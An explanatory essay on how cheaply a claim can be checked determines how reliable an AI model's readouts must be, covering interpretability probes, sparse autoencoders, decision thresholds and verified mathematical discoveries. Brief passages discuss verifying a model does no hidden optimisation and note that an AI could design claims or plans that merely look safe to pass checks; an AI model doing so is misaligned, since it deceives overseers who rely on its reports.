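# How the checkability of a claim sets the guarantee needed for knowledge taken from AI models

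## What does it mean to take knowledge from a model, and how can it be wrong?

A neural network learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters, until its predictions fit the data its developers give it. A person who inspects these numbers cannot read any statement from them. Yet some networks predict things that no human expert can, such as a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take such success as a sign that the network represents something about the world that people do not yet know. They count recovering that information among the aims of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally.

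Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its predictions but does not state in its outputs. For example, a model that detects a disease from a blood sample outputs a probability, but not what in the blood raised or lowered that probability.

Older kinds of scientific model can be interpreted without special effort. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a researcher who uses a straight line to predict pupils' mathematics grades from their Portuguese grades. The slope of the line, 0.77, is the rise in the predicted mathematics grade for each extra point in Portuguese, so it is already a claim about pupils. The researcher then replaces the line with a three-layer neural network that uses everything on record about each pupil. The average squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but no single number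 in the network means anything on its own, because its effect depends on all the others. To learn about pupils from the network, the researcher needs a readout, which is a procedure that turns the network's internal state into a claim a person can understand.

### The microscope proposal

Microscope AI is the idea of building a powerful model mainly for what people can read out of it. The name comes from Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019. That year, Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long exchanges with Olah, and warned that the account was Hubinger's own interpretation. Olah complained that most researchers who worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI) had accepted that somebody would have to build agents, systems that take actions in the world, even though they saw agents as the danger. Olah proposed that developers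 could train a model only to predict, look inside it, and use what they found to inform people's decisions.

An oracle, in this literature, is a system that people use for its answers. Like a microscope, it takes no actions. Olah's example was Google Translate, which as an oracle gives the user a translation of a sentence. The microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the translator. Someone who uses the blood model as an oracle learns that a certain patient is probably ill, while someone who uses it as a microscope learns which pattern in the blood goes with the illness and can look for that pattern in people the model has never processed.

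The following year Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, wrote the idea out as a procedure:

1. Developers train a predictive model on the data they want to understand.
2. While they train it, they use interpretability tools to verify that it performs no optimisation, that is, that it is not searching for whatever would best serve some goal.
3. They use the same tools to find out what the model has learned about the data.
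4. People make the decisions, with that understanding to guide them.

The verification is difficult. Hubinger left open whether modelling can be sensibly distinguished from optimising, since a model probably has to run some optimisation to answer a question such as which action would be best for a given agent. The verification also depends on a readout that can establish an absence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that such evidence is currently weak. Researchers often study a simplified stand-in for the model, and failing to find a dangerous mechanism in the stand-in does not show that the original lacks it.

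The other doubt is whether microscope AI would be useful. It would not help with fine motor control, or with the many small decisions for which hiring a person costs too much. Hubinger thought it best suited to a few large decisions, such as those of a chief executive, where keeping a human in the loop is cheap. Olah agreed that agents would probably outcompete microscopes, and was more hopeful about other uses of interpretability, such as auditing a model before release. Hubinger's answer has some tension in it, because large strategic decisions tend to rest on claims that nobody can test beforehand.

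People have already taken knowledge from models in modest ways. Sharkey and colleagues cite a project in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

When a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Most readouts work on these.

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. To build one, researchers collect inputs for which they already know the answer, such as blood samples from people with and without inflammation, record the activations each sample produces, and fit a simple function that predicts the answer from them. If the probe does well on new samples, the activations contain information about inflammation. Barez and colleagues argue that this result shows nothing more, because later layers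 may never use that information, or the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies inflammation. They therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means. A probe can also detect only the properties that researchers thought to look for.

Sparse autoencoders need no such list. They address a different difficulty, which is that single units in a network rarely stand for single things: Freiesleben and colleagues reproduce the case of one unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations *h* as a much longer list of features *z*, and then tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. In the standard version, its training minimises

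‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D(z) is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total activity of the features, so that most of them stay at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each input then switches on only a few features. A person, or another AI system, looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and gives the feature a label.

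Both the rebuilt activations and the feature labels can be wrong. The rebuilt activations lose some information. When researchers put a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 in 2024, the model's performance fell to that of one trained with a tenth of the computing power, as Sharkey and colleagues report. People choose the labels, and Barez and colleagues say these choices may be subjective.

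### Three errors

Suppose a readout of the blood model leads to the claim that short DNA fragments in the blood are a sign of the disease. The claim may be false for different reasons.

**The model is wrong about the world.** The blood samples are sound, and the readout accurately shows that the model treats short fragments as a sign of disease. But that link arose by chance among the few hundred people in the training data and doesn't exist in the wider population, so there is no knowledge of it to take from the model.

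Accurate prediction is only a limited safeguard against taking false knowledge from a model. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes models that forecast the paths of planets accurately but, when researchers probed them, proved not to have learned Newtonian mechanics. A perfect reading of such a model would yield false physics. The researchers could recognise the failure because they already had Newton's laws to compare it with. A biologist who reads an unknown mechanism out of a blood model has no such reference. Posner and colleagues advocate a rival way of building models and strongly criticise reading knowledge out of existing ones, but the evidence they cite is mixed. In models of protein sequences, sparse autoencoders recovered binding sites and structural motifs that biologists had already established.

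**The model is right, but the readout is wrong.** Here the model relies on chemical marks on the DNA, which do track the disease. It also computes the length of each fragment but doesn't use it to make the prediction. A probe for fragment length scores highly, so the researcher wrongly reports that the prediction is based on fragment length. A sparse autoencoder can lead to the same mistake if somebody labels a feature "short fragments" after looking only at the twenty samples that activate it most, when the feature tracks something else on all the other samples.

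Interpretability researchers have developed tests for this error. One is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. Another is to erase the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model's predictions get worse. If they do, the model was probably using the information, although erasure can damage neighbouring information too. If they do not, the test is inconclusive, since the model may store the same information elsewhere.

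**The readout is true of the model, but the data contain an artefact.** The clinic treating the patients might leave their blood standing for hours before freezing it, while the healthy volunteers' blood goes straight into the freezer. If the delay alone breaks DNA into shorter pieces, the model has found a real regularity in its data and the readout reports it correctly, but the regularity comes from the delay in freezing. Testing the model on samples set aside from the same data would not reveal the problem, because those samples were handled the same way.

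Olah once compared a neural network to a telescope, through which we learn a little about the instrument and a great deal about the stars. The comparison needs amending, because a network teaches us about a dataset rather than directly about the world.

Something close to this seems to have happened in cancer research. A team had reported that distinctive microbes accompany 32 of 33 types of cancer, and that machine-learning models could identify tumours from microbial DNA, for 20 types from the patient's blood. Most of the models were 95 to 100% accurate. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, re-examined the raw data and found that the original team had counted millions of human DNA sequences as bacterial. They also found that a later processing step, meant to remove differences between laboratories, had given some cancer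 types distinctive values. For example, the most heavily weighted input in a model that identified a cancer of the adrenal gland was a virus, but all 79 samples of that cancer had a raw count of zero for it. Processing had given 71 of them an identical value, and only 77 other samples out of more than 17,000 had a value as low. Someone reading the model's weights would have been correct to report that it relied on the virus, even though the raw data showed no virus in those samples.

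The original team defended its work in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, citing an independent group of patients in which it said other researchers had confirmed its conclusions. That confirmation bears on whether tumours carry distinctive microbes at all, but it cannot show that the virus was present in samples where its raw count was zero.

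### What a check adds

Better interpretability tools reduce only one of these errors, misstating what the model has learned. They check a claim against the model, and a claim that matches the model can still be false of people. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* identifies fragment length as a signal used by a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood. According to the paper, its method cannot tell whether such a signal reflects biology or an artefact of data collection.

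A reader may want to learn about a model or about the thing it models. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish these two aims and argue that research on interpretable machine learning often confuses them. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines the same distinction in a popular technique for attributing a prediction to a model's inputs. When two inputs are correlated and the model uses only one, the technique can attribute the prediction to that input alone, which is faithful to the model, or divide it between both, which is faithful to the data. The first version worked better for credit scoring, where a refused borrower wants to know what the bank's model did, and the second worked better for a problem in biology, where the researcher wants to know about cells.

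Readouts can still lead people to suspect an artefact. Gihawi and colleagues began their re-analysis because the published models relied on microbes that made no sense in human disease, some of them known only from the ocean or from extreme environments. But they had to know where those microbes live to find this odd, and they needed the raw data to settle whether it was an artefact.

A check is a test of the claim that relies on neither the model nor the readout, so it can catch all three errors. For the DNA fragments, researchers could draw blood from new patients and new healthy volunteers at another hospital, handle every tube alike, and measure the fragments with ordinary laboratory equipment. If the claim is false, the measurement should show it, whichever error produced it.

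Repeating an analysis on new patients with the same model and the same readout is a weaker test. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, applied sparse autoencoders to models of abdominal scans, radiology reports and laboratory tests, and found 4,463 statistical links between a feature and a later disease. They then ran the same models and autoencoders on other patients' records and compared the features with the diagnoses those patients later received. In a held-out group of 3,667 patients, 69.3% of the links appeared again. The figure was 74.3% at a second site with 17,224 patients, and 54.7% of the links testable at a third site, in another state. The diagnoses came from hospital records rather than the model, so the comparison could expose links that had arisen by chance, but not wrong labels, because a mislabelled feature would predict the disease just as well at a new site.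 A link that failed to reappear is not necessarily false, since a group of patients can be too small to show a real effect. A link that reappeared may still mislead about causes. Some features in this study, for example, picked up tubes and drains, which seriously ill people have in any hospital. Showing that something causes a disease, rather than merely accompanying it, usually takes an experiment.

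If researchers can measure the blood themselves, a false claim about it wastes some laboratory time. For other claims, an error is not acceptable because people cannot check for it. A model might represent in its activations what a policy will have done to a country after thirty years, and nobody can observe those thirty years in advance. Researchers who work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows truthfully even where people cannot check the answer, have claims like that in mind. This raises the question of when the readout itself must be trustworthy and when it is enough for it to be right sometimes.

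## How does a check lower the reliability that a source needs?

A person who has forgotten the code of a three-digit bicycle lock can open it by trying all thousand combinations. Each guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, which is good enough because a wrong guess takes only two seconds. Guessing is a bad idea at a cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong attempts, so there the person needs a source of codes that is nearly always right. The reliability a source needs therefore depends on how much harm its mistakes do. A check reduces that harm because people can discard a false claim before they act on it.

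### Finding an answer and checking it

Guessing works on the lock because checking a code is much easier than finding it. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls this gap the asymmetry of verification. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly confirm a finished grid. Adding two 900-digit numbers has no such gap, because confirming the sum means doing much the same addition again. Some ideas are harder to check than to propose. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people in general.

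People can make answers easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a program. Both take effort to prepare, but each new answer then takes almost none to check. Similarly, a laboratory that sets up a standard way to measure DNA fragments makes claims about blood easier to check.

The effort needed to check a claim also depends on what makes it true. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) distinguishes properties that human judgement settles, which are easy to verify, from properties that depend on the outside world, which are hard to verify. A reader can tell whether a summary is clear by reading it, but someone has to collect blood to learn whether short DNA fragments accompany a disease.

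AI has reduced the work of producing proposals much more than the work of checking them, as Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*. To check a scientific paper, a reader has to identify its main claims, find the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions and decide whether the evidence supports the claims. Every further reader who wants to be sure has to repeat most of that work. AI reviewers can do some of it, but *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that they detect only 21% of the errors in manuscripts. Newer models probably detect more.

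### When a check pays

A simple calculation from decision analysis shows how much unreliability a check can make up for. It needs six quantities:

- *p* is the share of readouts that are true.
- *s* is the chance that a true claim passes the check.
- *f* is the chance that a false claim passes the check.
- *c* is the cost of one check.
- *V* is the value of acting on a true claim.
- *L* is the loss from acting on a false claim.

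Suppose a laboratory checks every readout, acts on those that pass and drops the rest, which gain and lose nothing beyond the cost of the check. A readout is true and passes with probability *ps*, which brings in *V*. It is false and passes anyway with probability (1 − *p*)*f*, which costs *L*. The average gain per readout is therefore

*psV* − (1 − *p*)*fL* − *c*

Checking pays when this is at least zero. Solving for *p* gives the share of true readouts that the laboratory needs:

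*p* ≥ (*c* + *fL*) / (*sV* + *fL*)

In the blood model, suppose "acting" means developing a diagnostic test from a claimed sign of disease. Let *V* be 1,000, *L* be 100 and *c* be 1, in the same unit of money. If the check passes 80% of true claims and 1% of false ones, the threshold for the source's reliability is 2/801, or about 0.25%.

Of 10,000 readouts from a source that is right 0.25% of the time, 25 are true and 9,975 are false. The check passes 20 of the true readouts, which bring in 20,000, and about 100 of the false ones, which cost about 10,000. The checks themselves cost another 10,000, so the laboratory breaks even with this source.

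Without a check, every claim counts as passing, so *s* and *f* are both 1 and *c* is zero. The threshold becomes *L*/(*V* + *L*), which is 9.1% here. The check therefore cuts the reliability the source needs by a factor of about 36.

Now suppose that acting on a false claim costs 100,000, perhaps because thousands of patients would receive the wrong treatment. The table gives the share of readouts that must be true, with *V*, *s* and the cost of a check unchanged.

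| | Loss of 100 | Loss of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 9.1% | 99% |
| Check passes 1 in 100 false claims | 0.25% | 56% |
| Check passes 1 in a million false claims | 0.13% | 0.14% |

With the larger loss, a check that wrongly passes one false claim in a hundred no longer makes an unreliable source usable, because more than half the readouts would have to be true. A check that passes one false claim in a million brings the threshold back down almost to where it was, since the formula multiplies the loss by *f*. The stakes therefore hardly matter when the check is strict enough, but without a check the source itself must be reliable enough to justify the risk.

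Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a suspected disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Between the two, the doctor should test and act on the result, and above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. The formula for the lower threshold in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) is the formula above with *c* set to zero.

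De Rooij and colleagues' review includes a study in which researchers inferred doctors' decision thresholds from their choices about hypothetical HIV patients with different probabilities of tuberculosis. For a stable hospital patient with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, the doctors would treat without a test only above a probability of 79.6%. When a rapid molecular test was available, testing became worthwhile at 8.2%. For an unstable patient, who might die without treatment, the two figures were 3.4% and 0.08%. They add that a test with a real cost or a risk of harm may not be worth doing just above the lower threshold, which is the effect of *c*.

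The higher threshold applies to readouts too. In the example with a loss of 100, the laboratory does better to act on every readout without checking once about a third of them are true. The check would prevent some losses but would also reject a fifth of the true claims.

A laboratory whose readouts meet the lower threshold may still progress very slowly. At 0.25% true readouts, it runs 500 checks for every true claim that passes. If it can run only 500 checks a year, it confirms one claim a year, however many candidates the model supplies. With 10% true readouts, it would confirm 40. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that the cost of producing hypotheses will approach zero while the cost of physical testing stays high, leaving a backlog of hypotheses waiting to be tested. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*,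 likewise conclude from an economic model that the gains from better AI predictions may not appear without large investment in testing capacity. When people can check a readout's claims, greater reliability is still useful, mainly because it reduces the number of checks they need.

### What a pass should do to belief

Some people will want to know how likely a claim is to be true after it has passed. By Bayes' rule, the answer is

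*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

At the break-even point of the first example, this comes to 17%. The laboratory would be right to act on claims that are probably false, because the gain from one true claim makes up for the losses from ten false ones. Pauker (2005) similarly argues in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* that a probability well under one half can be enough to treat a serious disease if the treatment's risk is modest. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023), doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

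The formula is easier to use with odds, the ratio of the chance that a claim is true to the chance that it is false. A pass multiplies the odds by *s*/*f*. Pauker works this out for a typical scientific study, which detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none. A positive result multiplies the odds by 16, so if fewer than about 1 in 17 of the hypotheses tested are true, a positive result is still more likely to be false than true.

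*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) argues that the same standard of evidence can leave very different shares of false findings, depending on how many of the hypotheses were true to begin with. One of its examples is a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which perhaps ten really affect the risk of schizophrenia. The study has a 60% chance of detecting each real one and uses the usual 5% threshold for false alarms. A positive result that just meets the threshold raises a variant's chance of being real from 0.01% to 0.12%, so the finding is still almost certainly false. By contrast, when a good randomised trial finds a benefit from a treatment that had an even chance of working, the finding is right about 85% of the time. Reading millions of features out of a network is much more like the gene search than the trial.

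Repeated checks can quickly make up for a source that is rarely right. Suppose that 1% of readouts are true and that each check passes 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. The table tracks 10,000 readouts through three independent checks.

| | True claims left | False claims left | Chance that a surviving claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After one pass | 80 | 495 | 14% |
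| After two passes | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| After three passes | 51 | 1 | 98% |

The drawback is that almost half the true claims fail at some stage. People who want to find as many true claims as possible have to accept more false ones or use better checks.

The calculation must also count failed checks. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, calculated the probability that a claim is true when at least a given number of studies out of a larger set are positive. By their formula, a claim from the same source has a 47% chance of being true if it passes at least three checks out of ten, compared with 98% if it passes three out of three. Someone who runs ten checks and reports only three passes can therefore make the claim look more likely to be true than it is.

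A second check that fails in the same way as the first adds nothing, so belief stays at 14%. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, studied partial overlap by simulating drug development as a series of tests that each imperfectly predict a drug's success in patients. Adding a second test could even lower the share of good drugs among those that passed, if it agreed closely with the first but predicted success poorly. One good test often did better than several mediocre ones. In one comparison, finding one good drug took 14 candidates with a single test whose scores correlated at 0.9 with eventual success, and 70 candidates with three tests that each correlated at 0.6. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the share of good drugs more than screening ten times as many candidates.

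A check also needs to be more reliable as a search goes on. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, keep those that a verifier accepts and train on them. As such a system ups its count of easy discoveries, new true ones become rarer among its candidates, so false ones make up a growing share of what a verifier with a fixed error rate accepts. If false claims are to make up at most a tenth of what is accepted, and *s* is 80%, the check may pass at most 0.09% of false claims when 1% of candidates are true, but only 0.009% when 0.1% are true. In these systems, false positives matter more than false negatives, because a rejected true claim can come up again later, while an accepted false one goes into the training data and can lead the system to generate more like it. Formal mathematics largely avoids the problem, because a computer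 can check every step of a proof.

### Six properties of a checkable claim

Checkability is how cheaply, quickly, safely and conclusively people can check a claim before anyone acts on it. It depends on six properties, and each affects a quantity in the formula or people's ability to estimate one.

1. **Whether a test exists.** A test has to be likely to turn out differently if the claim is false. Otherwise *s* equals *f*, and a pass leaves belief exactly where it was.
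2. **Its cost and delay.** Both raise *c*. Delay can also reduce *V*, since a correct forecast of an epidemic is worth little once the epidemic is over.
3. **Whether testing is itself harmful.** In the worst case, failing the test is the very event that people wanted to avoid. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* raises this problem for methods of controlling an AI system far more capable than people, which researchers cannot safely try out on such a system.
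4. **Whether similar cases recur.** If thousands of comparable claims come up, people can count how many were true and how often the check was wrong, so they can estimate *p*, *s* and *f*. For a claim unlike any other they have to guess.
5. **Whether the check is independent of the model.** If a second AI model learned from the same blood samples as the first, it may confirm the first one's mistakes.
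6. **Whether someone could fake the evidence.** People usually measure *f* on honest errors. It can be far higher for claims that a person, or an AI system, has designed to pass.

Even proof checking raises the question of whether the checks are independent. *Trusting the Verifier*, from TPTP, a long-running project on automated theorem proving, considers systems that check one another's derivations and concludes, "Either they're all wrong or all right". It suggests relying on a deliberately weak checker that approves only small steps, since a simple program is easier to trust.

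People disagree most about faked claims. In a discussion of the post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, one side pointed out that it is easier to write secure software than to verify that a given program is secure, because a programmer can keep to methods that are easy to reason about, while a checker has to rule out every weakness that somebody might have hidden. It also argued that fraud is easier to catch than to commit only if nobody expects to catch all of it. The other side accepted much of this but replied that people need only a meaningful chance of catching fraud to delegate work to AI. Under the formula, both sides could be right. If the loss from a false claim is 100, people can accept missing some fakes. If the loss is 100,000, they can accept missing very few, and a good chance of catching each fake is not enough unless it also deters whoever produces them.

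The next table applies the six properties to five claims that someone might read out of a model.

| | A theorem | A protein binds a given target | A biomarker: short DNA fragments indicate a disease | A policy's effect in 30 years | A plan is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Does a test exist?** | Yes, a formal proof | Yes, a laboratory measurement | Yes, a study of new patients | Only waiting | Only partial tests, such as simulations and small trials |
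| **Cost and delay** | Tiny for a finished proof, though finding one may be hard | Low; days to weeks | High; months to years | Thirty years | Moderate for partial tests; the full test is carrying out the plan |
| **Is testing harmful?** | No | Hardly ever | Slightly | Yes, if the policy is bad | Yes, if the plan is unsafe |
| **Do similar cases recur?** | Yes | Yes, by the thousand | Yes | Rarely | Rarely, for plans with very high stakes |
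| **Is the check independent of the model?** | Yes | Yes | Yes, with new samples and ordinary equipment | Yes, once the outcome arrives | Doubtful, if the model also helps to simulate the plan |
| **Could someone fake the evidence?** | Hardly, if the formal statement matches the intended one | With difficulty | Unlikely, but an artefact can imitate it | The final outcome is hard to fake; early signs are easier | Yes, a planner could choose a plan that looks safe |

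For the theorem, *f* is close to zero, so even a source that is almost always wrong can be useful. The source for the protein claim can be nearly as unreliable. The biomarker needs a more reliable source, because each check is expensive and artefacts can raise *f*. The forecast can't be checked before anyone acts on it, so the first row of the earlier table applies, and at high stakes the source must be right about 99% of the time. The same is largely true of the plan, because its partial tests leave out the conditions that matter most.

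Wei's post argues that people can easily train an AI system to do a task when everyone agrees on how good a solution is, and when checks are quick, accurate, easy to run in large numbers and able to grade answers as better or worse. A check that takes a month is nearly useless for such training, but a biologist can wait a month to check one important claim. Wei's list does not include harm or faking. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* divides research on similar grounds into work that raises a measurable score, normal science and conceptual research.

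If Wei is right that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, training will help least with claims that are hard to check. Those are also the claims where people most need a readout they can trust.

### Where the formulas are too simple

The formulas treat each claim as either true or false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) traces this assumption to the interpretation of medical tests, where a patient either has a disease or does not. Many claims about the world are matters of degree. For example, DNA fragments might be shorter in sick people, but by too little to make a useful test. The claim that they are shorter would then be true, and *V* would be close to zero.

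A single pass rate also throws away information. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, object that Ioannidis's mathematics understates the strength of every study, because under it no study can provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replies that the equations accept any threshold of significance and that the examples ranged from 0.1% to 85% credibility, depending on the type of study. The lesson for readouts is that a claim that passes a check by a wide margin deserves more belief than one that barely passes, and a careful user would set *f* to match the result actually obtained.

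The assumption of independent errors is a more serious problem. A model favours patterns that predict well in its data, including artefacts such as the freezing delay, so its false readouts are not a random sample of false claims. A check on blood from the same clinic shares that flaw, so *f* is far higher for this claim than for ordinary false ones. Ioannidis represents such flaws by *u*, the share of analyses that should have come out negative but end up as findings anyway. Even without chance errors, a pass can then raise the odds in favour of a claim by a factor of at most 1/*u*. If 1% of readouts are true and *u* is 10%, belief after a pass cannot exceed about 9%, however large the study. The problem grows when people search many plans for the one that looks best, because the search picks out errors that the check misses.

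Finally, somebody has to know the rates. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objects that scientists cannot know beforehand how likely a hypothesis is to be true, since that is what they are trying to find out. This is correct for a single claim, where any value of *p* is a judgement, but it is much less of a problem for a source that produces many checkable claims. The laboratory can put its first few hundred readouts through a stricter test and use the share that pass as its estimate for the next few hundred. It cannot do the same for thirty-year forecasts until the first of them fall due.

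## What can an unreliable readout achieve when claims can be tested?

By the break-even formula, a source that is almost always wrong can still be worth using if the check on its claims almost never passes a false one. Mathematics and cryptography provided clear examples in 2026. In each case the claim came from a model's written output, not its internals, but the check would have worked just as well on a claim from a readout. In chess, medicine and neuroscience, researchers have extracted claims from predictive models and tested them on people. Those tests were less conclusive, so confidence in the claims depended more on the readout.

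### A counterexample and a set of seeds

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, in which every entry is a polynomial in the inputs. For some maps, every point has a region around it in which no two inputs give the same output. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map with this property never gives the same output for two different inputs, however far apart they are. Mathematicians test for the property by computing the Jacobian determinant from the map's derivatives and checking that it is a nonzero constant.

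In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a map in three variables that refutes the conjecture. With *u* = 1 + *xy*, it turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

- *u*³*z* + *uy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The Jacobian determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). A student who knows how to differentiate can confirm both facts on paper. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed them with the proof-checking program Isabelle on the day of the announcement.

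Finding the map was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that the determinant of such a map could contain about 1,300 terms besides the constant, all of which have to cancel. The map consists of three polynomials in three variables, each with only 120 coefficients at this degree. Tao therefore thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could have found the example by brute force. When a claim is easy to check, its source can be less reliable, but blind guessing would still have failed here, because hardly any random map has the right properties.

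The source did not have to be reliable about anything else. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that its writer asked Claude, a couple of days after the discovery, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open. That answer was wrong, but it makes no difference to someone who has worked out the determinant.

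The other example concerns the past, which is usually hard to check. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published elliptic curves for use in digital signatures. Each curve came from an arbitrary 20-byte number, its seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where it had got them, and some people suspected that it had picked ones that gave weak curves. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best available story, which was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence, perhaps one asking for a pay rise, and had since forgotten the wording. People could have confirmed this story by finding the sentence, but they could hardly have refuted it, because there was always another sentence to try.

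In October 2026 an Anthropic employee put the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the story. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the solution took less than 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from the clock. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote a separate program to test it (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The program starts the generator from a given second, takes 20 bytes at a time and rejects any that do not produce a valid curve. With a starting time of 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed of the curve P-256.

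This cannot be a coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 2²⁶ seconds, and none of the five main curves needed more than 2¹³ candidates, so the procedure could have produced about 2³⁹ seeds. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible 20-byte numbers. A wrong account would have about a 1 in 2¹²¹ chance of reproducing a given seed, and this account reproduces all five. In the formula, *f* is practically zero.

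The match explains how the NSA generated the seeds but not fully how it chose among them. The procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the agency published. Valsorda found no good reason for the gap but calculates that it does not matter for security. The NSA could have chosen among about 2³⁰ seeds by varying the starting time and the candidate, whereas the attack critics described needed a choice among 2⁷⁰.

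### What a machine-checked proof leaves to trust

Most mathematical claims have no check that fits on a page. For these, mathematicians can use a formal proof, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A computer does the checking because there are so many steps. The most popular system among mathematicians is Lean, a language for writing both statements and their proofs. Lean's kernel, a core program, accepts or rejects each proof.

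Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

In November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge made it with Claude and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper that people could read (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). The next day, the mathematicians and programmers who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct, which they could do without understanding the argument (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

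The certificate depends partly on the checking software, and Lean's kernel has had at least one bug that made it unsound. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore used several checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages. Two come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound. All the checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original could not interfere. Dozens of people also compiled the code and got the same result.

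A proof checker confirms that the code proves the statement written in it, but people have to judge whether that statement matches what they meant. Experts in number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the blog Xena, illustrates the problem in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) with a two-line attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that, for positive whole numbers, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard's version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. It is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

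Someone would discover this error, because nobody could prove the false statement. An error that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the writer had instead required *a* to be less than zero, no natural number would meet the condition. The statement would then be true because it covered no cases, and a very short proof would pass.

The gap can also arise without any error. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, nearly half of them with some Lean code. Buzzard estimates that in about 38 of 290 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" may easily believe that a computer has checked the main theorem.

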